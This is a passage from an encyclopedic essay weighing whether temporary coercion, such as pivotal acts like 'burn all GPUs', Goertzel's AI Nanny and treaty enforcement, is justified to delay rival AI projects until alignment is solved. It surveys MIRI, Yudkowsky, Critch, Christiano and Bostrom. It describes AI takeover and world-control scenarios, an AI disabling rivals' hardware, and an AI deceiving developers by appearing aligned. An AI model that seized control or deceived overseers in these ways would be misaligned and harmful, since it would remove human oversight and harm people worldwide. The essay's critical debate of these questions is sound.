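# Is temporary coercion justified to buy time for AI alignment?

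## What the question is and where it came from

AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend, even when the system is more capable than they are. No one has a method that researchers agree would work on a superintelligence, meaning an AI much better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Some researchers think that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would kill everyone or permanently deprive humanity of power over its own future. If they are right, alignment has to be solved before anyone builds a superintelligence. But companies and governments are competing to build the most capable systems, and any of them might build one before the alignment work is finished. A small number of writers, most of whom share this fear, have asked whether someone would be justified in stopping rival AI projects by force or compulsion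 for a limited time, so that researchers could finish alignment without a race.

One option is for researchers to work on alignment for years, relying on luck that no rival releases an unsafe system in the meantime. The other is for someone to coerce the rivals first, removing that threat so the research can continue safely. This requires someone with the means to coerce, the judgment to do it without starting something worse, and the willingness to stop afterwards.

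There is some reason to expect a careless project to win an open race. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, points out that an aligned superintelligence requires solutions to two problems, how to build a superintelligence at all and how to align it, while a harmful one requires only the first. His comparison is with nuclear fusion: engineers had the hydrogen bomb in the 1950s and still have no fusion power station. (The comparison carries only so far. Developers want their systems to do as they are told, so part of the alignment work pays for itself.)

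The obvious alternative to coercion is voluntary restraint, and the usual objection is that others would not follow. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011) wrote that if the United States stopped developing AI and other dangerous technologies, China and Russia would most likely see an opportunity rather than an example to follow. Anyone who accepts this and thinks the danger is near has to choose between some form of compulsion and letting the race to develop AI continue.

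Much of the vocabulary for this question comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California. In a statement of its strategic thinking, MIRI (2017) argued that good long-run outcomes probably require a "stable period" for careful work, and that the "acute risk period" has to end first. The acute risk period is the time during which some actor could build and release an AI that destroys or permanently disempowers humanity. MIRI's reason for this order was that people who make irreversible decisions under strong time pressure are likely to make them catastrophically badly. The statement does not mention force, and it does not specify what its "risk-mitigating technology" would do to people who want to keep building such an AI. But whatever ends the acute risk period has to keep every such project from succeeding. Some of those projects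 will not have agreed to stop, so preventing them from succeeding involves coercion.

### State risk and step risk

Much of the disagreement depends on a distinction that the philosopher Nick Bostrom drew in *Superintelligence* (2014) between state risks, which accumulate for as long as a situation lasts, and step risks, which come once, at a transition. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares humanity's position to that of a heart patient. Someone who leaves advanced coronary disease untreated faces a state risk, a small chance of dying on any given day. Bypass surgery is a step risk because the chance of death is much higher but the patient faces it only once. Waiting may be worthwhile if a more skilful surgeon will soon be available, but it also means more days at risk from the disease.

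Time therefore affects the two kinds of danger differently. The EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *State vs. step risk* gives asteroids as the standard state risk, since the chance of an impact by 2030 is higher than the chance of one by 2029. Because the total risk grows with exposure, there is always some reason to end a state risk early. With a step risk there is no general presumption for hurrying or waiting, and whether a delay helps depends on what people do with it.

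Launching a superintelligence is the usual example of a step risk. McAleese describes a sharp spike in danger at the launch and very little afterwards, because either the catastrophe has happened or an aligned superintelligence is there to prevent others. Delay lowers the spike if alignment researchers use the time well, but the state risks continue in the meantime. The natural ones, such as asteroids and volcanoes, are too small to be a reason to rush. McAleese cites the philosopher Toby Ord's figure of about 1 in 10,000 per century for all of them together. Nuclear war and engineered pandemics are larger risks. Besides extinction risk, Bostrom counts the ordinary deaths that occur during a delay. About 170,000 people die every day, many from diseases that an aligned superintelligence might cure.

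The distinction is less tidy in a race. For the project that launches a superintelligence, the launch is a step risk, and the project can choose when to take it. For everyone else, a world where several projects might each take that step is a dangerous state, and the danger grows with every month it lasts. Advocates of intervention want to replace that state with a protected period, during which no rival can release a catastrophic system and researchers can delay the final step until it is reasonably safe.

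Intervening is also a step risk. An attack on another country's data centres, for example, could start a war. The protected period that follows has its own state risks, because the guard may fail or may become unwilling to give up its role, and the ordinary deaths that Bostrom counts continue throughout. Both intervening and not intervening therefore involve a mix of state and step risks, and people who agree on every definition can still disagree about which is better because they estimate the size of those risks differently.

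### Who acts, and with how much force

"Coercion" covers everything from a fine to an air strike, and much of the argument about it goes wrong because one side is thinking of fines and the other of air strikes. Proposals differ in who acts and what means they use.

| Who acts | Lighter means | Heavy-handed means |
|---|---|---|
| A laboratory with its AI | Almost none, since a private company has no legal power over its rivals | The AI disables other projects' computers |
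| One state | Licences and limits on computing power for its own companies; a refusal to sell chips abroad | Cyberattacks or strikes on another country's data centres |
| A coalition of states | Joint export controls and sanctions | Joint sabotage, blockade or strikes |
| A treaty body | Inspections and penalties that members accepted in advance | Force against a member that cheats, or against a country that never signed |

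An intervention is heavy-handed if it destroys, disables or seizes other people's computers, uses or threatens armed force, or puts whole populations under surveillance. The term describes only the means, not whether the actor had the right to use them. A government that fines its own companies for exceeding a limit on chips is coercing them, but lightly. A treaty body that bombs a data centre is heavy-handed no matter how many countries voted for the strike. A person might reasonably think a heavy-handed act by a broad coalition is more legitimate than a lighter one by a single state.

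The laboratory's row is lopsided because a company, unlike a state, cannot start with licences and export controls and go further only if those fail. To stop its competitors against their will, it must either persuade a government to do it or use capabilities that no law gives it. Proposals of the second kind are therefore almost inevitably heavy-handed.

One design can also fall in more than one row. The machine in Goertzel's essay, linked to worldwide surveillance and a large force of robots, is clearly heavy-handed. He allows that one party might install it "without asking everybody else's permission", or that the most powerful governments might cooperate on it more closely than they do today. The surveillance would be the same either way, but the number of governments that agreed to it would differ, and presumably so would the number that tried to stop it.

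"Temporary" is just as vague. A short encyclopedia entry on Goertzel's idea on LessWrong, a discussion forum, lists three options for how long such a delay could last, which are for a fixed time, until certain conditions hold, or permanently. Goertzel chose a fixed time of 200 years and admitted that the number was somewhat arbitrary. MIRI's stable period instead lasts until the relevant actors have the knowledge and capabilities they need. A condition fits the purpose better than a date, which is easy to check but may well be wrong. However, somebody has to judge when the condition holds, and the obvious candidate is whoever holds the power that is supposed to lapse.

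### How the idea developed

The idea of using temporary coercion to buy time for AI alignment is about twenty years old in roughly its present form, and the proposed actor has changed more than the reasoning. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) used the term "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy. Goertzel proposed his AI Nanny in 2011. His journal article the next year, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, considers both a delay until humanity understands the transition better and a delay without end. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, proposed the "pivotal act", a single large action by one actor that ends the acute risk period. His usual example is an AI that melts the specialised chips on which other AI systems run. MIRI's 2017 statement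 combined these ideas into a sequence in which a developer aligns an AI just capable enough for a few engineering tasks, uses it to end the acute risk period, and leaves the larger questions for the stable period that follows. By 2025 the proposed actor was a group of governments. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called on nations to enforce a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it, and research into better algorithms.

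*Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”* corrects two misreadings of the 2017 statement. At least two readers took the sequence for MIRI's own plan, but it described what MIRI would be least surprised to see in a world where things had gone well. MIRI was not trying to build the AI itself. Others read "minimal aligned AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI with broadly human-level ability or better) as permission to do the bare minimum of alignment work, but "minimal" referred to the system's capabilities.

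Bostrom observes that Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty of unlimited duration in their 2025 book, yet seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a presumably very long delay. They have suggested that a team of genetically engineered geniuses might help the planet through the transition. A ban that waits for such people to be born, grow up and do the work is temporary only in the sense that it is meant to end.

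### Finishing the research, and the long reflection

How long a protected period must last depends on its purpose, and the literature conflates two aims. The narrower aim is to finish the technical work needed to build a superintelligence that does what its developers intend. The wider aim is to give humanity a secure period in which to work out what it values before it makes irreversible choices. Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), and William MacAskill, in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), call this period the long reflection. Ord places it after humanity has reduced the risk of destroying itself to a low level and before it starts shaping the distant future.

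Goertzel stated both aims in one sentence, saying the delay would give humanity time to work out what kind of transition it wants "and how" to bring it about. MIRI's stable period is similarly broad. It includes a full solution to alignment for autonomous systems and better judgment among the people who decide. MIRI argues that better judgment is needed because nobody can yet say much with confidence about what a good long-term future looks like.

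Solving alignment does not settle whose wishes an AI should serve. A chapter on the history of the field, *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, counts a system as aligned if it behaves according to the values of a particular entity, which could be a dictator. Even if that entity is decent, events could move faster than anyone can think about them. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* asks readers to imagine the discoveries of 1925 to 2025, from penicillin to the atomic bomb, compressed into a decade. Researchers might finish the technical work in that time and still leave the political and moral questions about its use unanswered.

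The difference matters to the case for coercion mostly because of how long each aim would take. A research problem has a rough end point, even if no one knows how far off it is, whereas moral reflection has none that everybody would recognise and could reasonably take generations. An argument for holding rivals back for ten years while engineers complete a defined piece of work does not justify holding them back for two centuries while humanity decides what it values. It would also be awkward to hold a free and open-ended discussion of values under the supervision of a power strong enough to stop any AI project on Earth. Someone can support the narrower aim and reject the wider one, or think the wider one is worth pursuing only without coercion.

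### The position in 2026

For most of its history this question was hypothetical, because the machines did not exist and rivals had not begun racing to build them. In a 2026 working paper, Bostrom, who had earlier helped make the case for patience, argued that for people now alive even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. Under many of the assumptions he tried, the best course was to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before full deployment. He also warned that poorly implemented pauses could do more harm than good. A pause at that point helps only if the projects close behind also hold off, whether voluntarily or under coercion.

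In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (June 2, 2026), the historian Niall Ferguson described two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. The United States government had resisted individual states' attempts to regulate AI and had left the matter to Congress. Ferguson saw little sign of an arms control agreement on AI and found only financial and physical constraints on either race.

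## The case for a single decisive act, and whether it needs solved alignment

If no company or government in the race will slow down voluntarily, one actor might still be able to stop all the others. Yudkowsky made the best-known argument for such a pivotal act in *AGI Ruin* (2022), which lists his reasons for expecting advanced AI to kill everyone on roughly the present course. Most of the entries are about why alignment is hard, but a few early ones are about what an aligned AI would have to accomplish. Combined with MIRI's 2017 statement, those early entries give the following argument.

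1. Once one project can build an AI that destroys the world, several others will be able to do the same soon afterwards.
2. A project that aligns its own AI does not thereby stop the next project from releasing an unaligned one.
3. Persuasion and ordinary regulation will not stop every such project in time.
4. Someone therefore has to act on a scale large enough to stop them all.
5. Nobody can do this yet with the means that humans already have, so the actor will need a powerful AI.
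6. Every extra capability makes an AI harder to align, so the actor should use the least capable AI that can still do the job, and give it only that job.

Yudkowsky's rough estimate is that two years after the leading project becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. He does not derive the figure, but he gives two reasons for expecting others to catch up. GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips used to train and run most AI systems) are everywhere, and researchers keep improving and publishing their algorithms, so ever weaker actors can do what only the strongest could do before. If every major developer agreed to stop, humanity would gain time, but he thinks the danger would return unless progress in both chips and algorithms stopped completely worldwide.

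Building a safe AI is therefore not enough. Yudkowsky remarks that a sponge is safe, but building one does not stop a competitor from destroying the world six months later. When people suggest using AI only for some harmless purpose, he usually replies either that the purpose requires a more dangerous AI than they think or that achieving it would not stop the competitor.

Yudkowsky argues much less for the claim that persuasion and regulation will fail. His example of a gentler plan is to release GPT-4 on Twitter to supply scientifically literate arguments, which he thinks would be nice to have but would stop nobody. That plan is easier to dismiss than a legal cap on computing power enforced by inspectors, and by 2025 he was himself calling for an enforced international ban. Someone who accepts the rest of his argument but is more hopeful about governments can still reject its conclusion.

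A pivotal act is meant to remove the first of two constraints on alignment researchers. They have to solve alignment before a deadline, because a careless rival may be close behind. They also have to get it right on what *AGI Ruin* calls the "first critical try", because once an AI is capable enough to kill everyone, a serious mistake kills everyone and nobody can learn from it. Yudkowsky thinks either constraint alone would make the problem extremely hard by historical standards, but he does not think alignment is impossible. He thinks that if we had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, with the simple methods that turn out to work, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. Without the deadline, researchers would still have only one try, but they could prepare for it for as long as they liked.

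### What makes an act pivotal

Alignment researchers also use a broader definition of a pivotal act, one that does not mention rivals at all. It covers any action that makes a large positive difference a billion years later. (They once used "pivotal" for catastrophes too, but by late 2021 they reserved the word for good outcomes.)

An act must have a very large effect to count as pivotal, a requirement meant to keep people from stretching the term. A paper on unemployed truck drivers would not qualify, even if a researcher seeking a grant for it argued that unemployment slows growth, slow growth makes countries more hostile, and hostile countries are more likely to race to build AI. That may be true, but the paper would be one small influence among thousands. Raising the chance of a good superintelligence from 10% to 90% would be pivotal, while raising it from 50% to 51% would be highly desirable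 but too small a change to count.

Some pivotal acts would coerce nobody. Suppose an AI could scan the brains of fifty alignment researchers and run the copies 10,000 times faster than ordinary thought. In one month, the copies would have more than 800 years to work on alignment. They might still fail, and a rival might still release something catastrophic within the month. But the actor would be buying time by speeding up its own research instead of stopping other people's, and anyone who wants to justify coercion ought to explain why nothing of this kind is available. The explanation is presumably that scanning and running a human brain would take technology at least as advanced as stopping the rivals would.

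Some people would rather drop the term "pivotal act". A commenter on the LessWrong post *Pivotal acts means something specific* complained that it introduces an artificial discontinuity into the range of possible actions and nudges people towards heroic ones, when heroic changes usually aren't how people make complex systems safer. Andrew Critch, in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, argues that many people and institutions could achieve the same result in many steps, with less extreme risks. Whether the discontinuity is artificial depends on the kind of danger rival projects pose. If any one of six projects can destroy the world, stopping five only postpones the catastrophe, so stopping all of them is sharply different from stopping most. If the danger from each project comes in degrees, and inspections or better security reduce it by degrees, that sharp difference disappears, and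 so does much of the reason for a single act.

### "Burn all GPUs"

Yudkowsky says in *AGI Ruin* that he does not advocate burning all the world's GPUs, his stock example of a pivotal act, and does not think anyone would really want to use a powerful AI to do it. The machines burning them would have to work in the open world and find chips wherever their owners kept them, which would make the AI in charge needlessly hard to align. He offers the example as a mild overestimate of the power a real pivotal act would need. If it were not an overestimate, he adds, it would be the minimal sufficient act, and he could no longer deny proposing it.

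The example is mainly useful as a test of alignment proposals. Yudkowsky asks how a given proposal would align an AI that could shut down all the GPUs in the world. He says many clever-sounding proposals fail this test because the AI they describe either could not do anything so powerful or would not be easy to align if it could.

Yudkowsky uses burning all GPUs to indicate how much power a pivotal act would take. Doing so would destroy property in nearly every country, including chips used for medical imaging, weather forecasting and video games, and many governments would treat it as an act of war. A real pivotal act might do much less damage, but Yudkowsky does not say what it would be. He writes that all known pivotal acts are outside the Overton window (the range of proposals that the public regards as acceptable), and he expects them to stay there. The moral case is hard to assess while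 advocates decline to describe the act, because whether an emergency measure is proportionate depends on whom it harms and how badly.

MIRI was more specific about the AI and the project behind it. The developers would understand their AI well enough to account for how it used all its computing power, and would modify it only in ways that preserved this understanding. The project would need strong security, a policy of keeping its research private, trustworthy command and a commitment to the common good. It would also need a long enough lead over its rivals to spend substantial time on safety.

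In 2017, MIRI did not believe that any project met all these conditions, and it expected that aligning most approaches to AGI after the fact would require delays of several years. It therefore wanted developers to choose designs that were easy to understand from the start. Developers instead built the large neural networks that dominate the field in 2026, which they train rather than design part by part, and nobody can give the kind of full accounting of these systems that MIRI had in mind.

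### What should happen after the act

Whoever stopped every rival AI project would then have enormous power, which Soares accepts is a serious moral hazard. He would prefer a competent worldwide collaboration to manage the transition to AGI, but since none exists, he thinks the task falls to whoever is in a position to prevent the catastrophe when it approaches.

Soares also thinks it would be wrong for such a group to decide how the future goes. He asks readers to imagine that the Romans had made their own morals permanent two thousand years ago, and sees no reason to think a modern company or government would do much better. So he thinks the group should do only what is necessary to end the danger. It should then pass the larger questions to some slower process that lets people change their minds, and make no lasting decisions of its own in the meantime.

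He is fairly optimistic about this stage, partly because human science has a good record on hard problems when a mistake is not about to kill anyone. Alignment researchers have also already thought about how to hand over the decision, and he does not find the problem especially tricky. He also expects a group able to align a powerful AI to be unusually sane and competent, and to see why it should not impose its own opinions on everyone forever. Rob Bensinger, a colleague at MIRI, helped him set out the argument.

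It is doubtful that a project competent enough to align an AI would therefore use it with restraint. The people who align the AI may not be the people who give it orders, since a company's board or a government could take control of the project once the AI's abilities became clear. MIRI listed trustworthy command as a separate requirement from technical understanding, which suggests it did not expect one to guarantee the other. Soares also takes comfort from the egalitarian outlook of alignment researchers, but this is evidence about a small circle who had thought about the problem for years, and the person in charge might not be one of them.

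### Goertzel's AI Nanny

Goertzel's AI Nanny would control the danger through continuous supervision instead of a single act. He describes it as only somewhat more intelligent than humans, though he adds that the gap might be as large as the one between humans and apes. It would have surveillance, robots, an explicit set of goals, and a strong inhibition against changing those goals or rapidly increasing its own intelligence.

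One of the Nanny's goals would be to prevent people from developing any technology that threatened its ability to carry out the others. A rival AI is the obvious example, but Goertzel also worries about synthetic biology and nanotechnology. He asks readers to imagine what a few hundred brilliant, disaffected young scientists could do if they teamed up with terrorists. Another goal would be to help abolish disease, involuntary death and the scarcity of basic goods. This partly answers the complaint that people would die during a delay whom a superintelligence could have cured. The Nanny would have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

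His argument has five premises. The first is that people cannot in practice halt technological progress. The second is that advancing technology lets small groups do more damage with fewer resources. The third is that humans will become less able to monitor what everyone is developing. The fourth is that an AI Nanny would be significantly easier to build than an AI that could reliably bring about a good Singularity, the point at which AI far surpasses human ability and transforms the world. The fifth, a value judgment, is that a permanent or very long restriction on new technology would be undesirable.

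The philosopher David Chalmers suggested that if no Singularity happens in the next few centuries, the most likely reason will be that humans or human-level AIs lost the motivation to bring it about. *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* presents an AI nanny as one way his suggestion might come true.

The Nanny is much more ambitious than MIRI's minimal system. An AI that performs one act has to behave well only until the act is finished, whereas the Nanny has to behave well for up to two centuries while it judges which new technologies are dangerous. It also has to predict public opinion, because Goertzel wants it to have a strong inhibition against doing anything that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew about it in advance. This safeguard is attractive, but it might prevent the Nanny from doing its job, because a strong majority might well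 oppose the surveillance.

Goertzel admits that much could go wrong. If researchers solved the hard problems in 20 years, everyone would have to wait another 180, and he recommends patience. If the problems were still unsolved after 200 years, one option would be to launch the Nanny again. He answers only "Oops" to the possibility that someone notices a fatal flaw just after the launch, when it is too late to undo the mistake. He defends the plan as better than the alternatives, and he says people should get a feel for how such a machine behaves before giving it too much power.

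### Whether the argument is circular

A pivotal act is meant to gain time to solve alignment. But an AI carrying out the act has to be aligned already, or it may do something worse than the rivals would have done. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon raised this objection to the AI Nanny and argued that a safe one would require solutions to most of the problems of aligning a superintelligence.

Let *a* be the alignment work that developers have to finish before an AI can safely carry out the intervention, and *b* the work they have to finish before they can safely launch a superintelligence that acts on its own. Muehlhauser and Salamon object that *a* is nearly as large as *b*. If they are right, developers gain almost nothing by coercing anyone, because they could do a little more work and launch the superintelligence instead. The intervention is worth attempting only if *a* is much smaller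 than *b* and developers can finish *a* before a rival releases something catastrophic.

Yudkowsky makes a related claim in *AGI Ruin*, that "there are no pivotal weak acts". Such an act, which many people had hoped to find, would let an AI stop every rival project while still being too weak to be dangerous. Yudkowsky argues that humans cannot already do this because the people running the other projects do not want to be stopped and are about as capable as those who would like to stop them. Google Maps is harmless, but it cannot help with this. An AI that tipped the balance would have to find solutions that its developers could not find and were not close to finding, and weakness alone would not make such an AI safe. He compares it to a nuclear core, which stays safe only as long as people actively maintain the design properties that prevent a meltdown.

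Yudkowsky doubts that developers could give the AI only the abilities it needs, because the best methods for solving one problem tend to work on others. No one can build a system that drives red cars but not blue ones, for example. Training is also difficult because developers cannot let an AI attempt the real act repeatedly and correct it after each failure. People would notice a failed attempt to burn all GPUs, and a misaligned AI might not leave anyone to correct it. Developers therefore have to train it on safer tasks and rely on its good behaviour carrying over to a dangerous one. But some problems may appear only when the AI is capable enough to cause them. For instance, it might learn to deceive its developers by looking more aligned than it is.

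Yudkowsky means all this as an argument that a pivotal act will be hard, and he still thinks that someone has to do it, though people sometimes read him as arguing against the attempt. He also doesn't think that *a* is as large as *b*. He asks for very little by the standards of the field, since he would accept an AI that completed a pivotal task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He says that practically all the difficulty is in getting from near-certain extinction to anything better, and that a project that managed this could probably get the chance of killing that many people below 5% with slightly more effort. He worries that no one is on course to achieve even this much alignment.

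### How much easier a bounded task would be

The main reply to the circularity objection is that a bounded task needs much less than full alignment. An AI with a single engineering task would not need the detailed and accurate grasp of what people value that an AI governing the world indefinitely would. A standard example among alignment researchers is to place two strawberries on a plate that are identical at the cellular level, though not the molecular level. This would take extraordinary technical ability but almost no understanding of ethics. Getting an AI to do it safely and then stop would be a smaller problem than aligning a superintelligence with human values.

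Bensinger is more hopeful about designing such an AI never to look for solutions to problems its developers do not want solved than about letting it look and relying on obstacles, such as limited hardware, to make it fail. He also wants it to fail safely if it turns out to be more capable than its developers expected.

Goertzel has a similar reply about the Nanny. He argues that it would not substantially rebuild itself, so it would avoid most of the very hard philosophical and technical problems of preserving a self-improving AI's original goals through changes nobody can foresee. He thinks giving goals to an AI of roughly human level is probably manageable if its designers build it around explicit goals, but may be harder if they copy the human brain without fully understanding it. He concedes that nobody knows how to state the Nanny's goals precisely. He would make it open to suggestions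 that it has misunderstood them, but admits that it could misunderstand that instruction too.

A bounded task does make *a* smaller, but by less than the strawberry example suggests. Developers can leave out most of ethics, but they still need the AI to stop when it has finished, accept correction, report honestly on what it is doing, and use only the methods they have approved. Limiting the AI's goal does not limit its methods. An AI that wanted only to put two strawberries on a plate could still decide that taking over a laboratory would help. This risk would be greater in an intervention, because rivals would resist and the AI would succeed only by being resourceful. The Nanny has this problem for 200 years, and Goertzel compares the gap between it and humans to the gap between humans and apes, which Yudkowsky would not call mild.

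### Acting without advanced AI

The other reply to the circularity objection is to do without the AI. A government can close a data centre using its laws, police, intelligence services and armed forces. If these are enough to stop the dangerous projects, nobody has to align an AI before the intervention, so the plan is not circular.

Yudkowsky's own reasoning is compatible with this reply. In *AGI Ruin* he says that humans cannot stop the other projects unaided because the two sides are on roughly the same level. That is true of two AI companies, since neither has authority over the other, but not of a company and the government of the country it operates in. It is also roughly true of the United States and China, so either government would have to rely on agreement, sabotage or the threat of war to stop the other's projects. The reply therefore works well for domestic projects and much less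 well for foreign ones. MIRI itself has since turned to governments and argues for a treaty.

A state that used inspectors or air strikes would avoid the risk of an AI exceeding its instructions, but it would need a longer protected period. A laboratory that had built an AI reliable enough to carry out a pivotal act would already have solved a good part of the alignment problem when that period began. Inspections and air strikes would bring the state no closer to a solution, so it would have to hold its rivals back until the whole problem was solved.

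## The case against any one actor planning such an act

A laboratory that planned to use its own AI to stop every rival would need years to prepare, during which it would have to hire people, deal with other companies and keep its plans more or less secret. The AI researcher Andrew Critch thinks this preparation would do serious harm even if the act never took place. He made the argument in two posts, *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (April 2022) and *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (June 2022).

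Critch agrees with advocates of a pivotal act that AGI could cause human extinction, and that building a safe one would not stop another project from building an unsafe one. But he doesn't think the first group to build AGI should therefore use it to destroy everyone else's hardware. He had heard that conclusion from dozens of people, some of them joking, and had met at least a dozen who meant it. He was relieved that none of the leading AI companies seemed to agree.

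### What the intention does before the act

The first harm Critch describes is that planning a pivotal act speeds up the race it is meant to end. Employees change jobs and talk, so other laboratories learn that a competitor is willing to break into their systems or destroy their machines. They fear for their property and even their physical safety, since an attack on hardware could go wrong and hurt people. They also conclude that whoever builds AGI first will decide what happens to the rest, so they grow more desperate and take more risks to get there first, perhaps to carry out a pivotal act of their own. This harm may come years before anyone has an AI that could carry out the original plan.

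The second harm is to the laboratory itself. It has to recruit people who will carry out, or at least tolerate, an attack on other companies' property across national borders. Critch expects such a team to distrust its neighbours, who will stop cooperating with it. As the team grows and its members know each other less well, a new employee who voices doubts will start to look like someone who might betray the plan. The person in charge also has to worry that people willing to violate others' boundaries for the greater good might do the same to their employer. Critch imagines one of them slipping out with a thumb drive and deploying the AGI against the company.

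If the team does get a powerful AI, it will be under pressure to use the AI before competitors can shut the project down or defend themselves. The team also most needs to be patient at this point, because it may not yet know whether the AI is aligned or only looks aligned.

These are predictions, and Critch doesn't give an example of a laboratory that went through these stages. AI companies also have many other reasons to race, so it is hard to say how much one company's intention would add to the race. The argument about recruitment seems stronger to me than the one about rivals would be on its own, because keeping the plan secret would not solve the recruitment problem.

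 The plan's secrecy would bring its own problem, because nobody outside could then judge whether the people in charge deserved any trust.

One commenter on the June post replied that the laboratory's attitude hardly matters. If the laboratory really had an aligned AGI, it would ask the AGI what to do, and the AGI would talk it out of a foolish pivotal act or into a wise one. Rivals could foresee this, so the plan should not frighten them. But rivals would be reassured only if they believed both that the AGI was aligned and that its owners would listen to it, and the harms Critch describes begin before there is any AGI to consult.

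In April, Critch himself suggested that a company should show its surprising new capabilities to neutral and influential outsiders, who could then help bring in regulation. Critics replied that governments had seen frightening demonstrations of gain-of-function research, which includes experiments that make viruses more dangerous, and had not banned it. They noted that this research has far less money behind it than AI, and that people already understand why plagues are bad. About a year later, one of these critics wrote in a comment on *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* that he should probably lose some credit for his prediction, because governments had moved marginally closer to stopping AI capabilities research. There was still no ban, and he did not expect one.

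### The "AI immune system"

In June, Critch described his preferred alternative to a pivotal act. He still wants humanity to change direction substantially, but not through a single institution. His example is an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet becomes much more secure and a network of electromagnetic pulse emitters, which disable electronics without a nuclear explosion, shuts down any equipment that appears to be running rogue AI agents.

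Critch would call it a pivotal act if a single institution imposed this system on the world, and a pivotal process if several states and companies separately designed, built and installed the emitters in different jurisdictions. He thinks the process is safer because it changes the world piece by piece, and more practical because nobody has to staff a laboratory with people who think like villains or keep alarming everyone else. He does not predict that humanity will manage it, and he asks readers to assume that the immune system would be enough if it existed.

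Yudkowsky replied in the comments that the example sounds less frightening than burning all GPUs only because it is vague. He asked who would run the emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would use against countries that refused. He also asked whether the plan included drones to kill political leaders who opposed it. He wrote that he had chosen the phrase "burn all GPUs" to be "frank about these things being scary".

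Another commenter, with a career in hardware and software systems, thought the emitters would probably still need chemical warheads, which would make them something like missiles with a small explosion. A false alarm would then launch one, possibly at a computer in China or Russia. Detection would also be difficult, because making the system less likely to destroy ordinary computers would make it more likely to miss a rogue AI. Engineers could keep improving the detector, but every software update would give an AI another chance to corrupt it.

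Yudkowsky is right that the immune system involves coercion. A country that doesn't want the emitters either stays outside the network, where a rogue AI could run undisturbed, or is pressured into accepting them. Dividing the construction among twenty governments does not change this. But Critch had never ruled out coercion. He objected to AI companies planning it. In April he had written that humanity should develop ways to destroy hardware in emergencies, and one of his examples of an emergency was "an irresponsible nation developing AGI unsafely".

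Critch's point about the route therefore still holds. Governments that install a system one at a time, under their own laws, can notice mistakes and stop, and nobody has to trust a private company with power over all of them. Yudkowsky is still right to ask for details, though, because Critch does not explain how the process would deal with a powerful country that refuses to take part.

Rob Bensinger added that a "safer" policy can be one that is less likely to cause a disaster or one that is less likely to be followed by a disaster. When American regulators blocked COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic, they reduced the risk that a bad test would hurt someone, but the lack of testing did much more harm. Similarly, a laboratory that refuses to attempt a pivotal act is less likely to be the one that destroys the world, but the world may be no less likely to end. Bensinger would happily choose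 a process if it were the most promising option, but he worries that complicated processes have more places to fail and make it harder to see which step is supposed to save the world. He also thinks making pivotal acts shameful to discuss would be a mistake if there is even a 10% chance that humanity will need one.

That last worry is compatible with most of Critch's argument. Researchers can discuss pivotal acts in public, where others can criticise them, without any laboratory hiring people to carry one out. The discussion may still frighten rivals, but much less than such hiring would.

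### Many small steps

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano doubts that any single act has to be pivotal. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, his 2022 response to *AGI Ruin*, he lists three ways in which aligned AI systems could reduce the danger from unaligned ones without attacking anybody:

- They could speed up alignment research. Christiano expects AI systems to be useful for generating ideas, finding problems with them and suggesting changes well before they are catastrophically dangerous.
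- They could demonstrate convincingly what an unaligned AI might do, which would make it easier to persuade governments and companies to be careful.
- They could use up what he calls the "free energy" that an unaligned AI would need to grow explosively. If aligned systems have already found the software flaws and taken the easy ways to make money, for example, a rogue system has less to exploit.

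Each of these steps makes a catastrophe somewhat less likely or postpones it, and the extra time allows further steps, so no single step has to end the danger.

Christiano also thinks Yudkowsky has misjudged the politics. A laboratory with enough power to restrict the world's computers could use the same power to dictate a new world order, and states would be right to see it as a threat to their existence. Christiano expects them to respond strongly and thinks a covert takeover would be much harder than Yudkowsky assumes. He argues that someone would need to be extremely confident that ordinary policy will fail before preferring a takeover, and he doubts that Yudkowsky knows enough about government to be that confident. He accepts that a policy of not building powerful AI would be an unusual success by historical standards, but he thinks its chance of success is much higher than the overall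 chance of survival Yudkowsky gives humanity.

The obvious reply is that small steps are not enough if one unsafe system can kill everyone. In an invented example, if six projects each had a 5% chance per year of releasing such a system, the chance that at least one would do so in a given year would be about 26%. If better research and security cut each project's chance to 1%, the combined chance would fall to about 6% per year, but it would still be about 45% over ten years.

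Christiano would question the assumption that the danger stays the same for ten years. Whether an AI can overpower humanity depends on both its abilities and the defences it faces, and he expects other AI systems to strengthen those defences as abilities grow. He thinks AI will get better at improving itself gradually, without crossing a crucial threshold. Before any system could defeat humanity using advanced nanotechnology, he expects slightly weaker systems to have already transformed research or killed people by more ordinary means.

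Christiano concedes that if incredibly powerful unaligned AI systems were already running on a server farm, humanity would have very little chance of keeping control. Small steps work only if they keep the defences ahead of the most careless project until someone has solved alignment. If abilities jump suddenly, or if dangerous abilities arrive before useful ones, there may be no time to take them. Much of his dispute with Yudkowsky therefore comes from different expectations about how AI will develop, and only some of it is about what a laboratory may do to its rivals.

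### The unilateralist's curse

A well-intentioned laboratory that keeps its team together and could carry out a pivotal act might still be wrong about whether the act would do more good than harm. If several laboratories could act, at least one of them is more likely to be wrong. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) show in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* how this can lead well-meaning people to do harmful things too often.

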